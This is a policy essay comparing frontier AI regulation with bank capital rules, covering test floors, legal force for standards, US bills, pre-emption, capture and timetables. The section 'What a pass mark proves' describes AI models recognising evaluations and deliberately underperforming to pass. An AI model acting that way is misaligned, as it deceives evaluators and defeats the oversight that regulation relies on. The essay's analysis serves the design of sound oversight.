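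*Courting Crisis* (Cecchetti, Kress and Schoenholtz, 2026) objects that the American proposal of March 2026 leaves out the floor. For trading risks, the proposal would even make the standardised figure a ceiling, so a bank whose own models showed more risk could use the lower standardised figure.

### A floor for developers' own tests

An AI developer that designs and runs its own tests has the same conflict of interest as those banks, since a low score means fewer safeguards and an earlier release. A floor would need a second measurement that the developer does not control. The figure of 72.5% has no obvious meaning for safeguards, but a regulator could apply the same idea to tiers:

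required tier = the stricter of (developer's own result) and (one tier below the outside result)

If outside evaluators put a model in tier 4 for biological risk and the developer's tests put it in tier 2, the model would need the safeguards for tier 3. The developer's evidence could lower the requirement by at most one tier.

The outside result could come from a common test set by a public body, but developers would then prepare their models for that test. Behn and colleagues doubt that risk models written by supervisors would have solved the problem in Germany, because banks would have changed their behaviour to suit those models too. The public body would therefore have to keep its questions secret and replace them often.

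A regulator could instead rely on a model's general ability. The European Commission's chapter already does this to relax requirements. A developer can skip parts of the process if, among other conditions, its model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a model that has already been through it. A regulator could also use general scores to tighten requirements. A model that scored higher than one that needed strong biological safeguards would need at least the same safeguards, whatever its own biology tests found. Developers advertise their general scores to customers and have little reason to understate them, so these scores might reveal what a developer really thinks of its model, much as interest rates did for the German banks.

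This would be too strict for a generally capable model whose developer had carefully removed dangerous biology from its training data. It would also give developers less reason to remove that material. An exemption based on outside tests would solve most of these problems, though the testing would take some time.

Regulators could also borrow Plosser and Santos's method and have several evaluators test the same model separately. A developer whose own results were regularly below the median would deserve a closer look, even if nobody could say which result was correct.

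### What a pass mark proves

AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then hide an ability or behave better than they would in ordinary use. Banks estimating a company's risk of default do not make the company more creditworthy by doing so. The chapter lists deception by models during testing among the possible sources of risk and requires testing methods that make it less likely.

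If dangerous models can recognise a test and hold back, a pass is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, even if the pass mark stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those and never fails a harmless one. Then 82 models pass, and two of them, or about one in 40, are dangerous. Now suppose half of the dangerous models recognise the test and hold back enough to pass. The test catches nine of the other ten, so 91 models pass, and 11 of them, or about one in eight, are dangerous.

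A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use, because the model may behave worse when it thinks nothing is at stake. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the models tended to discount evidence that their targets were real.

A model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks, so a test result that reveals a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the model has it. A low score is weaker evidence that the ability is absent. Regulators should therefore be more willing to add safeguards based on test results than to remove them, and should require some basic safeguards for every covered model, including those that pass.

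### Precise rules or broad principles

The chapter relies mostly on broad principles. Measures must be "appropriate", methods must be "state of the art", and readers should interpret every duty in light of its purpose. Broad principles suit a technology that changes faster than anyone can amend the rules, and they let a developer adopt a better method without waiting for permission.

The trouble with principles is that the developer interprets them first. The chapter's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever developers of the most advanced models accept as best. The "state of the art" has to go further than best practice, but a regulator who wants to enforce it must argue about frontier research with the company doing it.

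Precise rules are easier to enforce because outsiders can check simple facts, such as whether a report arrived within five days. Behn and colleagues think their evidence favours simpler rules with less discretion, at least where regulators would struggle to detect misreporting. But simple rules also encourage evasion. Basel I gave nearly all company loans the same risk weight, so a bank could lend to riskier companies at higher interest without needing more capital. An AI developer required to pass a fixed list of tests could likewise ignore any danger the tests don't cover.

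Basel II's formula was precise, but it failed because banks supplied its inputs. Such precision helps only if someone other than the bank can check those inputs.

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that the law should define what is acceptable and technical standards should define how a company demonstrates it. They point to EU data protection law, which companies often put into practice through an information-security standard, ISO 27001. They concede that the comparison is weak, because ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information, while an AI model can behave in new ways after it has been certified. The labels they propose for AI systems cover bias, energy use and the sources of training data, none of which would reveal much about catastrophic risk.

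The chapter's security rules offer a better pattern. They list specific measures, such as encrypting the weights, and let a developer use an alternative if it can show that the alternative achieves the same objective. An inspector can therefore check the developer against the list, and the developer must justify any departure from it.

Precise rules therefore suit evidence (what to record, when to file it and who gets access) and the safeguards every model needs. Broad principles suit the search for dangers and the design of tests, because a fixed list would soon be out of date. The rule about sample transcripts concerns evidence, so it should be stricter. The developer currently draws the random samples itself, and an outsider cannot tell from five transcripts whether the choice was random. The AI Office could instead draw several hundred from the complete set.

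## Giving the standard legal force

A duty to hand over test transcripts binds nobody until a legislature gives it legal force. American bank supervisors learned how much this matters in 1983, when a federal appeals court threw out the Comptroller of the Currency's requirement that a small national bank in Bellaire, Texas, hold capital equal to 7% of its assets. The court ruled that the agency had not shown that the bank needed so much. Within the year, Congress authorised the banking agencies to set minimum capital levels at their own discretion and to issue enforceable orders to banks that fell short. American regulators therefore already had the power to apply the Basel Committee's first capital standard when it was agreed in 1988.

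The examiners knew no more about the bank after the new statute than before it, but a court now had to give their judgement much more weight. AI standards can acquire legal force in several ways:

| Route | Who writes the standard | What makes a company follow it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company plan | The developer | A statute requires it to publish and follow the plan | California's SB 53 |
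| Recognised code or standard | Outside experts or standards bodies | A statute sets the duty, and following the text is one way to meet it | EU AI Act |
| Agency rule | A government agency | A statute lets the agency set rules and block models | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
| Industry body | The industry, under a public agency | A statute makes membership compulsory | FINRA, for American stockbrokers |
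| Pledge | Companies and a government | Reputation and political pressure | White House accord |

### Making developers follow their own plans

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The statute lists the subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, send the state summaries of its internal-use risk assessments, and protect employees who report dangers.

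California does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. The statute gives international standards very little force, since a developer only has to describe how it approaches incorporating them. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to withhold any model that gives a novice real help with a pathogen. It would break the law by releasing such a model, but probably not if it had first weakened the promise and explained why.

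This is still an improvement on a voluntary framework, which a company can quietly ignore. It also requires little of the state, whose lawyers can compare what a company promised with what it did without first deciding how safe a model ought to be. Such laws are therefore comparatively easy to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

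New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern but puts its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Illinois adds an annual independent audit. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its plan, but needs an external standard to judge whether the plan was good.

California may soon give AI safety standards legal force. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that companies would also undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, and that the state could order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI models to design their successors with no human input.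 The legislature would have to enact most of these recommendations. Newsom has already signed two narrower laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, so its government took little more than a year to conclude that company-written plans were not enough. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

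### The EU's code of practice and harmonised standards

The EU AI Act imposes duties directly. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act states these extra duties in a few lines, and the Code of Practice turns them into the detailed steps described in the previous section.

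European product law has worked in roughly this way since 1985. A law on toys, for example, sets general safety requirements, and a technical standard sets out how to test the toys. A manufacturer that follows the right standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities must treat the toy as lawful unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may use a different method, but must then prove that the method meets the law.

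Only a "harmonised standard" creates this presumption. For a standard to qualify under EU law, one of three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) must adopt it at the Commission's request, and the Commission must then publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption covers only the duties that the standard deals with, so a standard on protecting model weights would not help a developer show that it had tested properly for biological risk.

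Frontier models have no harmonised standard so far. The Commission's 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC concerned "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the two organisations missed their original 2025 deadline. The Code fills the gap for general-purpose models. Until a harmonised standard exists, the Act lets a developer rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, but doing so creates no legal presumption that the developer has complied. If the Commission thinks a signatory's testing was inadequate, the signatory can point to the Code as evidence, but the Commission does not have to rebut a presumption.

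The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act's duties still apply to Meta. Companies that do not sign have to show the Commission that their own methods are adequate, and the Commission has said that it may ask them for more information than it asks of signatories.

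This route lets technical experts update the details while elected legislators keep control of the legal duty. But standards bodies work by consensus, which is slow, and companies supply many of the experts. A harmonised standard that overlooked a danger could also make it harder to act against a developer that had followed it.

Another problem is that standards bodies usually sell their documents, so citizens may have to pay to read a text with legal effects. In a 2024 case about toy-safety standards, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing them because they form part of EU law. The Code at least avoids this problem because anyone can download it for free.

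### Agencies that can block a model

Three proposals in Congress would go further than either California or the EU. They would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have outsiders or officials test advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day.

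Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main elements.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | What justifies blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent verifiers | Commerce Department | "Imminent catastrophic risk", in the July text |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
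| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Regulator in the Commerce Department | No approval, no release |
| Amodei's outline | Independent testers, with evaluators inside the companies | The government | The government deems the model unsafe |

The last column matters most. Suppose outside testers estimate a one-in-ten chance that a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The developer disputes the estimate and wants to release the model on Monday. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the government would have to argue that a catastrophe was imminent, which is hard to do with a contested test, so the model would probably be released. Under MONITOR, the developer would have to make the case for release and could not go ahead until the regulator approved the model. SAFE falls somewhere between the two, because the government would have its own test results and could compare them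 with a safety standard it had set.

The Bellaire case shows that courts ask an agency for evidence that the conditions in its statute have been met, and there is little evidence about frontier AI of the kind courts are used to. Since 2024, American judges have also been freer to reject an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A regulator with a vague power to stop "dangerous" models could therefore spend months in litigation over its first order. Congress could reduce that risk by stating that a failed test, or a refusal to allow one, is enough to justify an order.

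FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three bills. Hashim and colleagues note that it has no binding federal safety standards. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version would have a new Under Secretary set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and license the verifiers. This resembles California's approach but adds a federal official to check the plan's contents. The bill's emergency power is broader than its everyday rules and could cover a model's development and internal use. According to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk, a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final order would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

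A regulator with power only over releases would miss some of the danger. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, involved an unreleased prototype. SAFE would require testing before a company uses a model internally or offers it to customers. Amodei would require a risk assessment earlier, before training.

SAFE and Amodei's outline also address the speed of development. SAFE would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, limit how fast a developer's models improve or the resources used to build them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Amodei suggests that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one.

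Banking has a precedent for limiting growth. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management. The limit lasted until 2025. The Federal Reserve could measure the bank's size from its balance sheet, but regulators have no comparable measure of AI capability. A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce, though it would have the same weaknesses as a compute threshold.

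SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability could cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face without anyone having to prove that a catastrophe was near.

Any agency that approves models needs enough people to examine them. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year and each model takes one team 50 working days. The agency would need 1,500 team-days, or six teams working all year. With three teams, it would have to make companies wait or cut each examination in half. In its critique of a federal blueprint from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the proposed gate would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. It also questions the need to build a private testing industry from scratch, suggesting that the government could assess the roughly five frontier companies faster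 and more independently. This favours SAFE's approach over the licensed verifiers in the other two bills, provided Congress pays salaries that can attract the testers.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has made the proposal closest to bank licensing. Her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require every AI company to obtain a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury. But Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, whereas an agency charters national banks. American legislatures granted bank charters one at a time in the early nineteenth century, which led to favouritism and bribery. In the 1830s, states began replacing this practice with general laws that let anyone who met the conditions open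 a bank. An agency applying published criteria would be a better model for AI than a vote in Congress on each company.

Some legislators want much narrower powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Others, including Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, want to ban "superintelligence" permanently. Casar responded to Amodei's outline by saying that Congress must prohibit AI too powerful for humans to control.

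None of these measures is close to becoming law. FRONTIER went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote on a combined package in December. Trahan is still discussing the revised version with Obernolte, who has not formally joined it. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress about which ideas could reach final legislation. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in early January will lapse.

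Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump could veto a bill. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override him. SAFE has one Republican sponsor. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but says divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain.

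### Whether state laws survive

In the United States, a federal statute can override state law (pre-emption). It can set a "ceiling", which stops states from requiring more than it does, or a "floor", which lets them add stricter rules.

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The order cannot repeal state statutes and relies mainly on lawsuits and conditions on federal money. The White House has also lobbied state legislators directly. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill that covered much the same things as California's law. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

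Proposals in Congress would instead limit state law. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have pre-empted, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models. In response, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the provision in court to attack state protections. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would still bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those subjects are most of what the laws in California, New York and Illinois cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the pre-emption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations.

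On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would keep more protective state laws and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). SAFE's sponsors call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three leading bills now pre-empts stronger state laws, which they consider a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. But Congress as a whole has not settled the question of pre-emption.

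Developers have a reasonable case for a single national rule. They release the same model in every state, and fifty different audits of it would waste money and the time of scarce experts. So far, though, the states have mostly copied one another. California, New York and Illinois share the same compute and revenue tests, and Utah's bill had them too. The recommendations in California could cause state rules to diverge. A California cap on recursive self-improvement would affect the whole country, because so many of the leading developers do their research in the state.

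Federal rules can also be stronger than the state rules they displace. FRONTIER's July definition of a critical safety incident, unlike California's, apparently covered theft of model weights and loss of control even when nobody was hurt. A federal ceiling would therefore have improved incident reporting in California but stopped the state from strengthening it further.

It is also not always clear which law protects people more. If a state required developers to publish test results that a federal regulator wanted to keep confidential for security reasons, each could call its own rule the safer one. If the statute's only test is which law is "more protective", the courts have to settle such disputes. SB 53 has a more practical solution for incident reports. The state can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer can then comply by following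 the federal rule.

Bank regulation gives a reason to be wary of federal ceilings on state rules. In 2004 the Comptroller of the Currency declared that national banks did not have to follow many state lending laws, including laws against predatory mortgages in states such as Georgia, because it wanted uniform rules for banks that lent across the country. This removed protections in the part of the market that went on to cause the 2007–09 crisis, although many of the worst lenders were not national banks. In 2010 Congress restricted the agency's power to override state consumer laws. A federal AI regulator could make a similar mistake, and state laws would then be the only backup.

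### An industry body on the model of FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. Bloomberg reported the same month that the Trump administration was considering a similar independent regulator, with input from industry, to vet AI models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is another body of this kind.

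FINRA's authority depends on federal law, which requires most firms that deal with the public in securities to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can review its punishments. FINRA can fine a member or expel it, and expulsion usually puts a brokerage out of business. An AI body without compulsory membership could make no comparable threat, because a developer that disliked a ruling could resign and keep training models.

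Supporters argue that such a body can hire experts at salaries a government department could not pay, charge the cost to its members and change technical rules faster than a legislature can. This would all help with frontier AI, where most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that built them.

The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, used financial history to criticise the idea in September 2026. That history includes a serious failure by FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers in 70 of the 100 most active stocks on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, when competition might have reduced it to 12.5 cents. A 25-cent gap cost an investor who bought and sold 1,000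 shares $250 instead of $125. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police the dealers, who had great influence over it. The association agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years and to separate its regulatory arm from the market.

One reply is that government supervisors fail too. Bernard Madoff had been a senior figure in the NASD, but the SEC also missed his fraud despite repeated warnings. Another reply is that an industry body can have better safeguards than the NASD had in the early 1990s. FINRA's board, for example, now has more public members than industry members. The NASD reformed because a public agency investigated it and could force changes.

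A more basic problem with the comparison is that there are so few frontier developers. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it depends little on any one of them. A body with five frontier developers would depend on each for about a fifth of its fees, if they paid equally, and expelling one would shut down a large part of the industry. Staff who left would have few places to work except the companies they had supervised. Members could have a commercial interest in punishing a rival, or in going easy on one another because each expected to need the same favour later.

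Courts may also limit how much power Congress can give a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision, because the government must supervise private organisations that exercise its power. An AI body that could block a model would face the same challenge. A safer design would let the body test models and propose standards, while a public agency approved the standards and signed the orders.

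### Pledges to the White House

Trump has favoured what he calls "self-policing". In September 2026 he signed an accord on AI regulation with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP describes it as voluntary and mostly about measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, though it did not rule out regulation. A White House group called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

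A developer that misses this deadline breaks no law. Pledges can still have some legal effect, because American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public about what they do. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it could face legal action. A company that announced its withdrawal would give others much less reason to sue.

Governments can also press companies to keep a promise that is voluntary on paper. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in the same month his administration used export controls to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, away from the public. It also asked for a limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The administration lifted the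 export controls by the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Members of both parties demanded to know the controls' legal basis, and a legal technology company sued.

Hashim and colleagues consider MONITOR's licensing system a formal version of what the administration already does. Formalising it would be safer and also fairer to developers, who currently cannot know which test they must pass or how to appeal. The government can now block a model one month and drop the matter the next. Voluntary pledges take far less time to arrange than a statute, and they let companies and auditors practise before a law arrives. But they fail if a developer believes it must release a dangerous model to keep up with a rival, which is when they are most needed.

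### Who benefits from the rules

Frontier companies have changed their public positions more than once. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023 but opposed SB 1047, California's first major frontier safety bill, in 2024. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing. In September he urged the industry to slow down, and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

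The incidents of that summer probably account for some of this. A more cynical explanation is that established companies want rules that suit them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process now called regulatory capture. One way this happens is through compliance costs, which can take up a smaller share of a large company's revenue. If the rules cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with Anthropic's recent revenue of $17 billion a quarter would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on them. A competitor with revenue of $500 million a year would spend 4%.

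Revenue and spending thresholds reduce this advantage by sparing smaller companies the heaviest duties. Some of the large developers' proposals would also hurt them, such as the lower compute threshold that Anthropic wants. A government power to block a developer's best model has no obvious commercial value to that developer. Trump made a version of this argument by asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant it as a reason to dismiss their warnings, but it also counts against the idea that they are asking for rules only to make money.

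Capture is more likely in the technical detail, which few outsiders read. Large international banks lobbied to use their own risk models under Basel II, arguing that this would measure risk more accurately. Only banks that could afford to build such models and get them approved benefited, and in Germany those models turned out to understate risk. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that let developers choose the tests, decide what counts as a pass or select their own verifier. A company could publicly support a strict-sounding statute and later weaken it through those choices.

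Companies must still take part, because regulators cannot write workable tests without knowing how the models behave. The EU had independent experts draft its Code after taking comments from developers and others, which is better than letting the companies write it. A regulator could also publish every change that developers request to a draft standard, with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. Competitors and researchers could then spot changes that would help one company but reduce safety.

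## Setting the timetable

Even after a bank capital standard has legal force, banks usually get several years to meet it. Each of the Basel Committee's four main packages came with a timetable:

| Package | Agreed | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I | July 1988 | Capital of 7.25% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1990, 8% by the end of 1992 |
| Basel II | June 2004 | Ready for use by the end of 2006; the EU started in 2007–08, the United States planned to start in 2009 at the earliest |
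| Basel III | September 2010 | Common equity of 3.5% in January 2013, 4% in 2014, 4.5% in 2015; a further buffer of 0.625% in 2016, rising each year to 2.5% in 2019 |
| 2017 package | December 2017 | Start planned for 2022, then postponed to 2023; output floor of 50% in 2023, rising to 72.5% in 2028 |

The Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010) sets out the Basel III steps, and the Committee's table *Basel III transitional arrangements, 2017-2028* gives the current dates for the output floor. All of these dates are deadlines, and a country may move faster.

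### Why banks get time

In 1988 some countries thought 5% was a reasonable first target for their weakest banks. A bank at that level with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have had $5 billion of capital. To reach 8% at once, it would have had to sell $3 billion of new shares or cut its risk-weighted assets to $62.5 billion, mostly by lending less. But if it earned $700 million a year and paid no dividends, it would have built up the extra $3 billion within the four and a half years of the Basel I transition, perhaps with little effect on its borrowers.

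The Committee gave this reason again in 2010. Large banks needed a lot of new capital, and the Committee wanted them to raise it by keeping their profits and selling shares while they continued to lend. Economies were still recovering from the financial crisis, so a sudden cut in credit would have done serious damage.

A deadline several years away also made the rule easier to accept. The Committee decides by consensus, so it needed the consent of countries whose banks were short of capital and would be hurt by the rule. Some countries needed the time to pass new legislation.

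In one request that applied immediately, the Basel Committee's 1988 text asked banks below the target not to let their capital fall, even temporarily, while they worked towards it. The Group of Ten's banks with substantial international business also kept to the timetable, and the Committee confirmed in September 1993 that they were meeting the minimum.

### What the long schedules cost

Basel II might have softened the financial crisis, but it came too late. An article published by the IMF (2008) explains that many countries had not fully applied it when markets began to seize up in the summer of 2007. Legislatures had been slow, and banks and supervisors had to train staff. American regulators published their final rule for the largest banks only in December 2007, and a bank then had to complete a trial run and three transitional periods. The old rules had encouraged banks to move loans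 off their balance sheets by packaging them into securities. They had also required too little capital against risky securities, and Basel II raised that requirement.

It is hard to know how much an earlier start would have helped. Basel II also let banks use their own risk models, and in Germany those models understated the risk, so a faster timetable would have brought in a bad rule sooner along with a better one.

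The 2017 package has been slower still. The bank in the earlier example of the output floor has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standard weights and €55 billion under its own models. On the Committee's timetable, the floors of 50% in 2023 and 55% in 2024 would not affect this bank. Its required capital would first rise in 2025, from €4.4 billion to €4.8 billion, and would reach the full €5.8 billion in 2028, ten years after the Committee agreed the rule.

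Few large jurisdictions have kept even to that timetable. The Committee postponed implementation by a year so that banks and supervisors could deal with Covid-19. Its members "unanimously reaffirmed" that they expected full and timely implementation, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision announce deferral of Basel III implementation* (2020). The EU began applying most of the package in January 2025, two years after the revised date, and the United States has still not started.

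American regulators published their first proposal in July 2023. It would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%, according to the law professor Zaring (2026), or by as much as 20%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). The banks lobbied hard against it, and the regulators never finalised it. On 19 March 2026, under a new administration, they published a replacement package that would lower requirements from existing levels. Federal Reserve staff estimate cuts of 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next tier and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026).

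The Basel rules themselves account for none of the cut at the largest banks. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026) breaks down the 4.8% as follows:

+1.4% (Basel rules) − 3.8% (surcharge on the biggest banks) − 2.4% (stress tests) = −4.8%

So a package that started as a way to finish the post-crisis reforms became a way to loosen other parts of them. Kress and his co-authors, who oppose the change, put the reduction at nearly $88 billion for the largest banks. They also report that those banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026, and they attribute the buybacks to the regulators' plans.

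As of early December 2026 the package was not final. The Federal Reserve (2026) had finished a set of changes to its stress tests on 30 September. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote on the Basel rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). Banks were still asking for changes, including to a rule that would require some capital against unused credit card limits, but Portfolio found that bankers and lawyers no longer expected major changes.

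One part of the proposal shows how long a remedy can take to follow a problem. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after the value of its bonds had fallen. The new rules would require banks of its size to count against their capital any unrealised losses on bonds they might sell, but Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) notes that they could phase this in over five years. If the phase-in began in 2027, it would end in 2032, nine years after the bank's failure. Kress and his co-authors point out that the change would still leave out bonds that a bank says it will hold until they mature. Silicon Valley Bank had moved billions of dollars' worth of bonds into that category.

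The American delay then slowed other countries. In January 2025 Britain postponed its version by a year, to 1 January 2027. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) attributes this to uncertainty about other countries' timing and concerns about competitiveness and growth. The British rules on using internal models for trading risk will take effect a year after that, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026).

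The EU postponed its own trading-risk rules twice, by a year each time. Its law allowed no further delay, so in June 2026 the European Commission instead adopted a temporary "multiplier". For three years from January 2027, this would cancel out the extra capital for banks that the rules would hurt, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) calls this a three-year delay. The European Parliament and the member states had up to six months to object. The Commission was by then also planning permanent changes to keep European banks level with American ones, according to Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*.

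Each authority in this chain could delay the 2017 agreement without rejecting it, by saying that it was waiting for another. Meanwhile, banks had more time to argue for weaker rules.

### The AI timetable

AI laws have so far moved much faster:

| Date | Law | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
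| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law | Duties similar to California's |
| 2 August 2027 | EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act | Duties for most high-risk systems, postponed from August 2026 |
| 2028 | Illinois law | Annual independent audits |
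| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery, postponed from August 2027 |
| 18 months after enactment | SAFE AI Act (draft) | The main federal requirements |

The two postponements come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The technical standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were still not ready. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased but still had to tell customers about their chatbots from August.

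The Omnibus did not move the dates for general-purpose models, so the rules most relevant to catastrophic risk stayed on schedule. One reason may be that these rules did not depend on the missing standards. Developers could instead follow the Code of Practice, which was finished in time.

California gave developers about three months between the governor's signature and the first duties, and Illinois gave them about five. A short wait was reasonable because the duties are mostly to write documents and report incidents, and the largest developers already had safety frameworks. Audits need more time because somebody has to train and approve the auditors. A federal agency that had to hire teams to test models would also need more time.

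The usual reasons for giving banks time therefore apply only in part to AI developers. A developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter does not need years of profits to pay for keeping test transcripts. It may need years to protect a model's weights against a foreign intelligence service, because that can mean rebuilding data centres and changing how its researchers work. A requirement to hold a very large reserve or insurance policy would give developers the same problem as banks, which needed years of profits to comply. Legislators also still have to win votes, and a delay is an easy concession to offer.

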